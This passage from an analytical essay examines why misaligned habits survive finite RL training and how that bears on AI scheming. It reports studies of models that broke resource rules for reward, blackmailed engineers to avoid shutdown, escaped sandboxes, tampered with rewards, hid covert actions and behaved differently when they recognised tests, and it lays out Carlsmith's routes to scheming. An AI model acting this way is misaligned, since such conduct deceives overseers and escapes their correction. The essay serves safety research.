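Several explanations can also be true at the same time. Developers who train without a KL penalty can immediately rule it out as a cause, but outsiders can't do so for most closed models.

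### Longer runs that made things worse

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* tracked a misbehaviour over the course of a training run. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to finish computing jobs using its own capacity and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the tools let the model exceed it, and the reward counted only finished work. The paper counted a violation as "profitable" when the model broke the rule and earned more than any rule-abiding strategy could.

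When a quarter of the training tasks offered such a violation, the model's violation rate in test attempts rose from 18.8% at an earlier stage of training to 97.9% after 128 updates. On a second task, which involved allocating resources, the rate rose from 25% to 83.3%. Someone who saw only the earlier figures might well have recommended more training.

The remedy was to change the reward by subtracting one point from any attempt that broke a rule. In theory, this makes obeying the rules the best strategy only if the penalty exceeds the extra reward from the best violation. In one test of 48 attempts, the original model committed profitable violations 12.5% of the time. After training on the task reward alone, the rate was 70.8%, and after training with the penalty it was zero. (Zero out of 48 is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%.)

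With the penalty, violations of any kind fell from 27.1% to 8.3%. The four attempts out of 48 that still broke a rule gained nothing from it. Incomplete training is a more plausible explanation for these four than for the 97.9%, because the corrected reward penalises them. A longer run with the same penalty would show whether they persisted because there were too few updates.

The same research also found that misbehaviour survived in situations missing from training. A model trained with the penalty only on software validation committed no violations in 48 restricted attempts at that task. The protection only partly carried over to resource-allocation tasks, which the model had never trained on. It committed profitable violations on those tasks 27.4% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a model trained without the penalty.

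These experiments varied the run length and the reward but not $\beta$. The closest evidence on $\beta$ comes from Ackermann and colleagues, whose maths model collapsed without a KL penalty or similar restraint. We would expect a change in that direction if the reward were faulty, but they measured overall accuracy and did not track a single habit across several values of $\beta$.

A similar problem arose with a production model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of the model's RL training in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviours and changed the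 environments. This approach makes sense for a habit that grows with training, but it would not remove a habit the model already had when training began.

Anthropic later reviewed its RL environments and flagged more than 10% of those in its production mix for problems including exploitable rewards and broken tasks. To test the effects of such faults, it trained a model on 80 real environments known to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that faulty rewards can cause serious misbehaviour, but because it deliberately concentrated the faults, it does not show how much of the misbehaviour in released models they cause. Anthropic says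 it does not believe that cheating in training is the only cause.

### Training close to the test

The best published evidence that misbehaviour can survive because training missed some situations comes from Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the training meant to make the model behave well might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, training for other purposes might have generalised badly, or gaps in the safety training might have left the model to fall back on its pretraining. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of chat conversations without tools, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own.

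The first attempt to close the gap used about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% on three tests covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Better example answers, in which the AI reasoned about its ethics and values, brought the rate to about 3%. Using roughly three times as much data brought it to about 1%.

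However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises *users* about their own ethical dilemmas, improved results on the original tests by as much and also did better on the audits. Released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

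The number of examples therefore mattered on the original tests, where tripling the data cut the remaining rate by about two thirds. The larger set probably also contained more varied dilemmas, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length. For the audits, the kind of example mattered more. A low rate on a test that resembles the training data is weak evidence about whether the wider disposition has gone, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make the remaining misalignment harder to detect.

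Their case against a faulty reward is less complete. They tracked several versions of a smaller model through RL and found that alignment improved in all of them, including one without any special preparation. But they chose RL environments that target harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about whether training for coding or other skills had contributed to the blackmail. One would also expect misbehaviour to become less frequent during RL if the original safety training had been too short.

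In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed to their chat environments for harmlessness training, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Misbehaviour on the blackmail-type tests then fell somewhat faster per training step. So a number of training steps that is too small with one set of inputs may be enough with another.

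The reward model may also have been a problem. When the researchers used it to select training examples, the results were even worse than the fall from 22% to 15%. They believe it was poorly calibrated for these situations. If so, adding the missing situations to RL might have achieved little without better scoring.

A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a search for failures in a broad range of other simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript, despite the reported progress on the original blackmail tests. These failures are consistent with training that didn't cover such situations, but a failure in a new setting does not by itself show what training lacked.

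### Behaviour that depends on being tested

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran the best-known attempt to train out the behaviours associated with scheming (Schoen et al., 2025). They taught two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test, before they acted. In 26 evaluations unlike the training, covering more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

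This is a roughly thirtyfold reduction on situations the models had not trained on, so situations missing from training cannot have been a severe obstacle. The cause of the remaining 0.4% is less clear. Comparing one version from before training with one from after doesn't show whether the rate was still falling. If doubling the run would have halved the rate, as expected under plain policy gradient, researchers would need about 12,000 test attempts per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

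The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that this recognition reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. The researchers therefore could not rule out that recognition explained part of the improvement.

If training had changed only o3's ability to recognise tests, and o3 never acted covertly in tests it recognised but still did so 13% of the time in the others, it would have to recognise about 97% of tests to bring the measured rate down to 0.4%. It would have to recognise even more if it sometimes acted covertly in those too. If it instead recognised half the tests and never acted covertly in them, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 0.8% in the other half. Recognition alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the rate in real use could still be several times higher than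 0.4%.

Anthropic tested more directly whether recognising tests affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed signs of recognising tests about 13% of the time, far more than its predecessors. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition seems to account for only part of the improvement.

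Such a result is consistent with concealment but does not prove it. Anthropic suspects a more innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Concealment in the sense that matters for scheming also requires the model to hold back *because* it wants to avoid correction. Two models could misbehave at the same rates when they recognize a test, and at the same rates when they don't, but differ in whether they have this motive.

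Recognising a test can also make a model misbehave more often. In a later assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In an artificial reconstruction, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model that suspects a test may be more willing to carry out an attack because attacking a simulation harms nobody.

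Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence to find out which beliefs mattered. Making the surroundings look more real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous proof that they were real stopped it. Claude Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was a real company, and extra evidence of this barely changed how often it went on interacting with the target (69% without the evidence, 67% with it). Permission mattered much more for Opus 4.7. A notice on the target system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

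### What developers have disclosed about recent models

Sandbox tests provide the clearest residual rates for recent frontier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. These are the shares of scenarios in which each Claude model used credentials or files from outside it:

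| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between the last two is about four scenarios, which is too small to count as evidence. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but it is between different models. They may differ in pretraining, RL environments, rewards and length of training, so the fall doesn't show which of these mattered.

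Help Net Security does not explain the improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary that Anthropic published with the model. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Recognising a test can raise or lower such rates, so the true rate could be above or below 3.1%.

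Anthropic disclosed more about a related fault in its models up to Mythos 5.1. It calls this fault biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence that an action could do real harm. Anthropic found examples in transcripts from RL runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the reward directly encouraging them. Adding more alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic says this may be why the problem has declined in newer models, but that it could not identify a single root cause. More alignment environments could help by covering new situations or by providing more corrections, so the result doesn't show whether the earlier training missed relevant situations or made too few updates. It also doesn't explain the sandbox figures for Mythos 5.2, which came later.

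OpenAI has said less about GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October 2026 release it shelved after internal tests, and the press accounts give no rates of misbehaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

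Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports only that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles, and the model had become better at not giving up on tasks too soon. However, OpenAI did not say that training against giving up had caused the overreach.

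According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the remedy was to keep the same base model and use RL that rewards the correct behaviour. That plan is compatible with most of the five explanations, because more RL would supply extra updates and could also bring new situations or a better reward. Because the model was worse than its predecessor, some of the misbehaviour may also have been new rather than left over from earlier training.

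### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The habit of following planted hints would be a good test case. The original gpt-oss-20b had it before anyone trained it in, and a program can check the answers. Researchers could train on two of He and colleagues' four kinds of hint, grading code and metadata fields, and keep system notes and claims from experts for testing. They would start with an ordinary RL run with a moderate KL penalty, then continue from its final version in several ways:

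- with the same training, for two and four times the original length
- with a lower $\beta$, for the same lengths
- with the two missing kinds of hint added, while keeping the number of updates on the old kinds the same
- with a reward that people have checked and corrected

The extra training lengths matter most for the second branch, because a weaker penalty has little visible effect until the model has had time to change. In the third, keeping the old updates constant ensures that changing the inputs doesn't also change the training budget. The researchers should repeat each branch with different random seeds, since chance in the first few updates can determine which behaviour RL reinforces.

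The researchers can check the reward more directly than by waiting for the rate to rise. They can collect outputs in which the model followed a hint and see whether these scored lower than honest answers to the same questions. If the hint-following outputs did not score lower, premise 2 of the removal argument has failed and the length of the run is irrelevant.

They would then test every version on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of hint, in prompts that look like an exam and others that look like an ordinary user's request. If the rate falls only in the exam-like prompts, the model's recognition of a test is affecting the result. Suppressing the internal activity linked to that recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would be a second check, although it might disturb other behaviour too. Neither method would show why the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

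The tests would have to be larger than the 200-question set that He and colleagues used. Distinguishing a 4% rate from a 2% rate takes about 1,100 attempts per version, and each tenfold drop in both rates requires about ten times as many.

Developers of closed models could do part of this without new training. They normally save checkpoints during a run, so they could test these and plot the rate of a misbehaviour against the number of updates. Seeing that the rate was still falling at the end, had long been flat or was rising would rule out some explanations. Publishing the curve would also reveal much less about a company's methods than publishing its training recipe.

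## What surviving dispositions mean for scheming

A coin model that still occasionally takes a cupcake is not a schemer, because it doesn't try to hide its goal. If a model can finish training with a wrong goal and no hidden plan, scheming is only one of several ways training can go wrong. But if a model still has a wrong goal when it learns how its training works, it could scheme to protect that goal.

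### Which classes of model slack keeps alive

Carlsmith sorts the models that training might produce into four main classes. For the coin model, when training also contains cupcakes, they look like this:

| Class | Why it collects coins | Reward where cupcakes are in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | It wants coins | Full |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | It wants gold things | Less than full |
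| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Coins bring reward | Full, minus any cost of reasoning about reward |
| Schemer | High reward helps it gain power later | Full, minus the cost of longer reasoning |

(An episode is the period over which the consequences of an action can affect its reward.)

Little slack rules out the second class. If all four classes were equally likely at first, removing it would raise the probability of a schemer from 25% to 33%. With more slack, the second class remains possible.

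*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats selection for high reward as evidence about a model's motives, and everything else that makes a motive likely, such as pretraining, as the prior. It argues that motives that earn less than the maximum reward could keep a lot of influence, because developers are unlikely to train AIs all the way to optimal behaviour. For example, many current models probably finish RL without learning some forms of cheating that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

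Slack also weakens one argument against expecting schemers. A schemer has to work out that high reward serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether it is time to defect. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning may noticeably lower its reward. Suppose the model writes out this reasoning, which lowers its reward by 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds rule cuts the odds of taking a cupcake by a factor of 22,000 but cuts the odds of this reasoning by only about a tenth. A moderate amount of slack could therefore be the worst, because training would remove the visible fault but leave an inefficient schemer in place.

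A short run can reverse that order. If one prompt in a thousand offers a cupcake, a 20% habit lowers average reward by only 0.0002, while scheming on every prompt lowers it by 0.01. Training would then usually act on the scheming first.

### From a proxy goal to a schemer

The worrying route starts from a goal that training failed to remove. Carlsmith calls it the "training-game-independent proxy-goals story", because the goal arises without any help from training-gaming. It has four premises:

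1. A proxy goal survives in the model.
2. The model comes to understand that it is in training and how training works.
3. The goal is ambitious and reaches beyond the episode.
4. The model concludes that performing well will protect the goal, and acts on that conclusion.

Slack mainly affects the first premise. If a proxy goal already had a 50% chance of surviving, making its survival certain would at most double the probability of this whole route to scheming, as long as the other premises stayed equally likely.

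The earlier calculations support the first premise for habits that lower reward only slightly or appear on few prompts. But such a habit may not amount to a goal. A model that takes a cupcake at one in a hundred opportunities doesn't obviously have anything it would make plans to protect. Still, a habit that is rare on average can reflect a strong motive in a narrow context. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of Claude 3 Opus, which rarely schemes in general but does so for values related to animal welfare in some contexts and long-run harmlessness in others.

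The number of corrections a model receives before it understands its training matters more than the number in the whole run. During that early period, developers can offer the model choices that expose a long-term goal. For example, they could let a model that wants gold coins over all time give up coins now for more coins later, and then train it not to accept. Once the model understands its training, it may turn the offer down to avoid correction. Carlsmith warns that this early period may be brief, because a model that has read enough text already has most of the relevant knowledge.

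The second premise has the best evidence, since current models often recognise tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from a late training checkpoint. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It took the grader into account, but this is not evidence about whether it wanted power.

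Carlsmith doubts the third premise most, calling it "one of the weaker parts of the classic story". Training does not directly reward a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalises the model whenever such concern lowers reward within the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem but spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century, and so loses the reward. Curiosity or power may be useful in many episodes, but that gives a model no incentive to pursue them beyond the episode. The coin model's habit is likewise only a preference for cupcakes within reach.

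There are also reasons to expect long-term goals. A goal like "solve this problem" has no built-in time limit. A model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, so a limit it learned in training need not correspond to a fixed period of real time. Or a model with many different impulses about gold might reflect on them and decide that it wants as many coins as possible, forever. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this last possibility, since people who reflect on their goals often still choose short-term ones. Developers may also encourage long-term goals because they want models that can carry out long projects. Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop the kind of long-term goals that motivate scheming.

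*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) considers the special case of a model that wants reward itself. Such a model might care only about reward in the current episode, or about reward for every copy that shares its weights. The two motives differ in training only if one episode can affect another, which seems rare at present. The broader motive could therefore survive even if the model didn't hide it. Finite training and KL penalties have little to do with this, because the two motives earn the same reward and even a converged run would not separate them. Among near-future reward-seekers, the post tentatively gives 55% to those that care about the current episode, 25% to those that have broader aims and protect them, and 20% to those that have broader aims but don't protect them.

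Even a long-term goal leads to scheming only if power would help achieve it. Many people assume it would because they accept the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of this thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AIs will seek power and disempower humanity. Scheming could still arise if the general thesis is false, since it takes only one surviving goal that power would help achieve. But if Thorstad is right, we can't assume that power would help achieve any given goal.

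The fourth premise is that performing well would protect a goal as much as the story requires, which Carlsmith considers "at least non-obvious". Training keeps adjusting a model even when it performs well, and Carlsmith thinks this could keep changing the model's goals, especially if they are tangled up with its abilities. Once the model is training-gaming, the content of its goal may also stop affecting what it does, so the goal could drift.

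If finite training and KL penalties let a model keep its goal even when it pursues that goal openly, the model has less reason to hide it. But if the model does hide the goal, such weak training is also less likely to alter it.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming, by any route, at roughly 25%. That estimate assumes a model that is coherently goal-directed, somewhat better than human level and aware of its situation, so it already assumes the second premise. He regards the proxy-goal route as a real concern. Slack seems to make that route modestly more likely, but neither a KL penalty nor an early stop gives a model longer-term goals, and the premise that it has such goals is the most doubtful one.

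### When training itself makes the schemer

Carlsmith also describes a route to scheming, the "nearest max-reward goal" story, in which the model's goal need not start out long-term. When the model comes to understand its training well enough to training-game, it still has a proxy goal that earns less than full reward. If making the model a schemer is the easiest way for SGD to bring it to full reward, SGD will do that.

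A model might help people with science but sometimes follow its curiosity at the expense of the task. Training could correct the model's goal so that it is only to help. Training could also make the curiosity long-term, so that the model does what the developers reward now in order to satisfy its curiosity later. Either change would bring full reward.

The main reason to expect the second change is that many different goals would motivate scheming. Carlsmith compares this to living within ten miles of ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones. If each restaurant is about equally likely to be close, the nearest is probably Chinese.

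The comparison works less well if the Chinese restaurants are all in the same distant neighbourhood. Schemer-like goals may be clustered in a similar way, because a model that cares only about the episode needs a longer time horizon to have any of them. Earlier training has also pointed the model roughly at the rewarded goal, and narrowing "round gold things" to "gold coins" looks like a small correction. If the model is a collection of habits with no separate goal to replace, making it a schemer means redirecting all of those habits.

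Limited training makes this story less likely, partly because there may be little reward to gain. Perfect training-gaming can gain the coin model only what it currently loses to cupcakes. If one prompt in a thousand offers a cupcake, that is 0.0002 points on average at the start and 0.00001 once the habit is down to 1%. Any scheming that lowered reward by more than this would make the model score worse. (A real model has many faults, so it would have more to gain.)

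A strong KL penalty would also work against scheming. At $\beta = 1$, with the starting model as reference, keeping the 20% habit gives an objective of 0.80, and reducing it to the optimal rate of 8.4% gives 0.86. A schemer that never took a cupcake would earn full reward but incur a penalty of 0.22, for a total of 0.78, which is worse than the starting model. At the tiny values of $\beta$ in recent recipes, the penalty is too small to have this effect. The penalty depends only on outputs, so it is the same for a schemer and a genuine coin-seeker that behave identically in training.

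The strongest obstacle is that SGD moves in small steps. Carlsmith discusses an example from Evan Hubinger, in which training turns a model that wants gold coins during the current episode into one that wants them over all time. Dropping the time limit is simple to describe, but the gradient reflects only the effects of tiny changes. If a slightly longer horizon still ends before the model could escape correction, it may give the model no reason to scheme and so bring no extra reward. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and whom no tiny change in synapse strengths seems likely to make devote himself to the far future.

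If no path of small improvements exists, a longer training run won't help. If one does exist, a limited run may end before the model reaches the end of it. Carlsmith doesn't rule such paths out, because people have wrongly thought that eyes could not evolve by small improvements, and intuitions about very high-dimensional spaces are poor.

In one version, SGD can produce scheming gradually. A weak long-term drive may already exist among many others and produce a little training-gaming. If that training-gaming earns extra reward, each small increase in the drive's influence raises reward further. A surviving disposition could supply such a drive, which would connect the two routes. The training budget also matters in this version, because a rare behaviour grows slowly at first.

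Carlsmith calls the small-steps objection relatively strong but is still left with substantial additional worry. Limited training seems to count more clearly against this route than in favour of the first one, because it holds back the whole change in this route but mainly affects one of the four premises in the first.

### The dispute over whether slack is welcome

Carlsmith tentatively prefers less slack, and he objects that relying on slack for good values is wishful thinking. He mentions one possible reply, which is that a policy such as "just be honest" may be simpler or more natural than one of lying whenever it helps, and some people stick to honesty even though it doesn't always benefit them.

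*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), gives a fuller reason to think that the values left by training are not arbitrary. It argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, which need not include any thought of reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot learns to recognise trash, pick it up and throw it away. Later it discovers that the button delivers the reward. It leaves the button alone, because it has no habit of acting for the sake of the button and can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer cares about trash.

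On this account, values that form early can persist even though a different policy would earn more reward. TurnTrout adds that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy don't apply in practice, because they assume far more exploration than any real agent would do. A person doesn't become addicted to a drug they have never taken, however rewarding it would be. Selection for reward also doesn't have to produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who mostly pursue other things.

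Carlsmith, by contrast, suggests that evolution may have left humans a lot of slack so far, and that much longer selection might produce creatures that pursue their genetic fitness far more actively. If so, human values are good evidence about what limited selection leaves, but they don't show that further selection would leave the same values in place.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an alignment forum, reports a more direct objection from the writer gwern, who argued that a broad range of RL algorithms do produce agents that optimise for reward. The essay's stated scope is now model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO. PPO and GRPO, the usual methods for language models, are both of this kind, so the narrower scope matters less here than it would for game-playing systems that plan ahead.

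Pretraining is a bigger problem for the argument, because language models have read about reward before RL begins. For this reason, TurnTrout's 2025 follow-up withdraws the claim that an agent early in RL wouldn't yet know about reward. TurnTrout now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL won't spontaneously produce a model that reliably chooses reward over completing its task. One piece of evidence is an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

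A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggests a middle position, that models such as OpenAI's o3 optimise for reward "in some very weak sense". On this view, the models try to solve the task and will do strange new things to solve it, but what they treat as a solution is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and can include tampering with the code that tests their answers.

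Even if early values persist as TurnTrout describes, they may not be good. A model would protect a bad value in the same way, and a model that refuses to be changed because it would then stop pursuing its current goal comes close to meeting the fourth premise of the worrying route. In a note to the essay, Quintin Pope says the robot would probably want control of the button so that no one could update its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope classes this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking.

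The case for less slack has a weakness too. Strong pressure makes it more certain that a model will earn high reward, but much less certain why. Three of the four classes in the table earn full or nearly full reward, and one of them is the schemer. If the reward is flawed, the motive the developers intended earns less than other motives, so reducing slack selects against it. *The behavioral selection model* describes a technique called inoculation prompting that can reduce this problem. Developers change the training instructions to match what the reward favours, so that a model doesn't lose reward by following them. That seems a better plan than hoping slack preserves the right values, and it also makes it safer to train hard.

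### What testers can see

A model that openly takes cupcakes will also take them in front of testers. If it takes 1% of the cupcakes it is offered, testers need to offer about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it take at least one. If it takes 0.001%, they need to offer about 300,000. A very rare disposition can therefore go unnoticed even if the model doesn't hide it, but testers can still find it by running more tests or by searching for prompts that trigger it. A schemer that recognises tests, however, might behave well in all of them.

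Hidden goals can be hard to find even when researchers put them there. Anthropic built a model organism with a hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models. Black-box red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour without access to the model's internals, did not uncover the objective.

Some models that care about their training would be easier to catch than schemers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container. A model that wants only reward in the current episode should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. A schemer would decline, and so would a model that wants to keep its influence after release. The test also fails if the model doesn't believe the developers, which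 is quite likely.

A surviving disposition is safer when it is visible than when it is hidden, mainly because developers can choose how to respond, though they can still choose badly. Redwood Research describes a company that is racing competitors and whose training keeps producing visibly misaligned models. The company can release one anyway, train against the warning signs and perhaps teach the model to hide them, or fall behind.

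### Longer training as a remedy

Longer training can further weaken dispositions that survive a short run, but under plain policy gradient the benefit shrinks quickly. Just reducing a disposition from 1% to 0.1% takes about 905 units of time.

The equation also describes how a rewarded disposition grows. Suppose the model training-games in 0.1% of its outputs and earns one point more reward for doing so than for its usual behaviour. Training-gaming would rise from 0.1% to 1% in the same 905 units, then reach 50% after another 108. The model would look harmless for most of the run, because most of the increase in training-gaming would come near the end.

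Training-gaming rarely has such a large advantage when the reward is accurate. If the only remaining fault is a 1% cupcake habit, training-gaming gains at most 0.01 points, and its rise from 0.1% to 1% would take at least 90,000 units. So the danger of a longer run depends mostly on whether thinking about the grader earns extra reward elsewhere, such as on tasks with faulty checks.

Højmark and colleagues have measured something close to this in a real run. They took several checkpoints from an o3 capabilities training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents describe graders that reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference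 in how often the two copies write list comprehensions measures how strongly the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

This difference tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. A test of honesty showed similar growth. The model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise not to use a certain tool. Its belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

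The method seems to measure roughly what it should, since a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on its rewards scored 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. Their results are therefore evidence that longer RL can increase attention to the grader, but only indirect evidence about scheming. The results also come from a single run, and safety training might have changed the trend.

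Redwood Research argues that if developers keep selecting against visible misalignment, they may end up with kinds that are harder to see, including scheming. Højmark and colleagues add that training against misbehaviour may only change what a model believes the grader rewards, without changing its underlying preferences.

A longer training run could also remove scheming. If a schemer does nothing in training but earn reward, its unused long-term plans may fade until it simply wants reward. *The behavioral selection model* calls this "the instrumental becomes the terminal". Carlsmith also considers whether training might first produce a model with long-term goals and then turn it into a reward-seeker, which needs less reasoning. Nobody knows whether this would happen faster than training-gaming spreads, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

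These limits favour adding corrections selectively over extending every part of a run. If one prompt in a thousand offers a cupcake, raising that to one in ten speeds up removal a hundredfold without adding updates elsewhere. Developers would do best to add such prompts early, before the model understands its training well, and to check the result with tests that they never train on. Redwood Research warns that even keeping tests out of training isn't enough, because other changes to training can also teach a model to avoid detection. Developers therefore need to find out why a model's test results improved.
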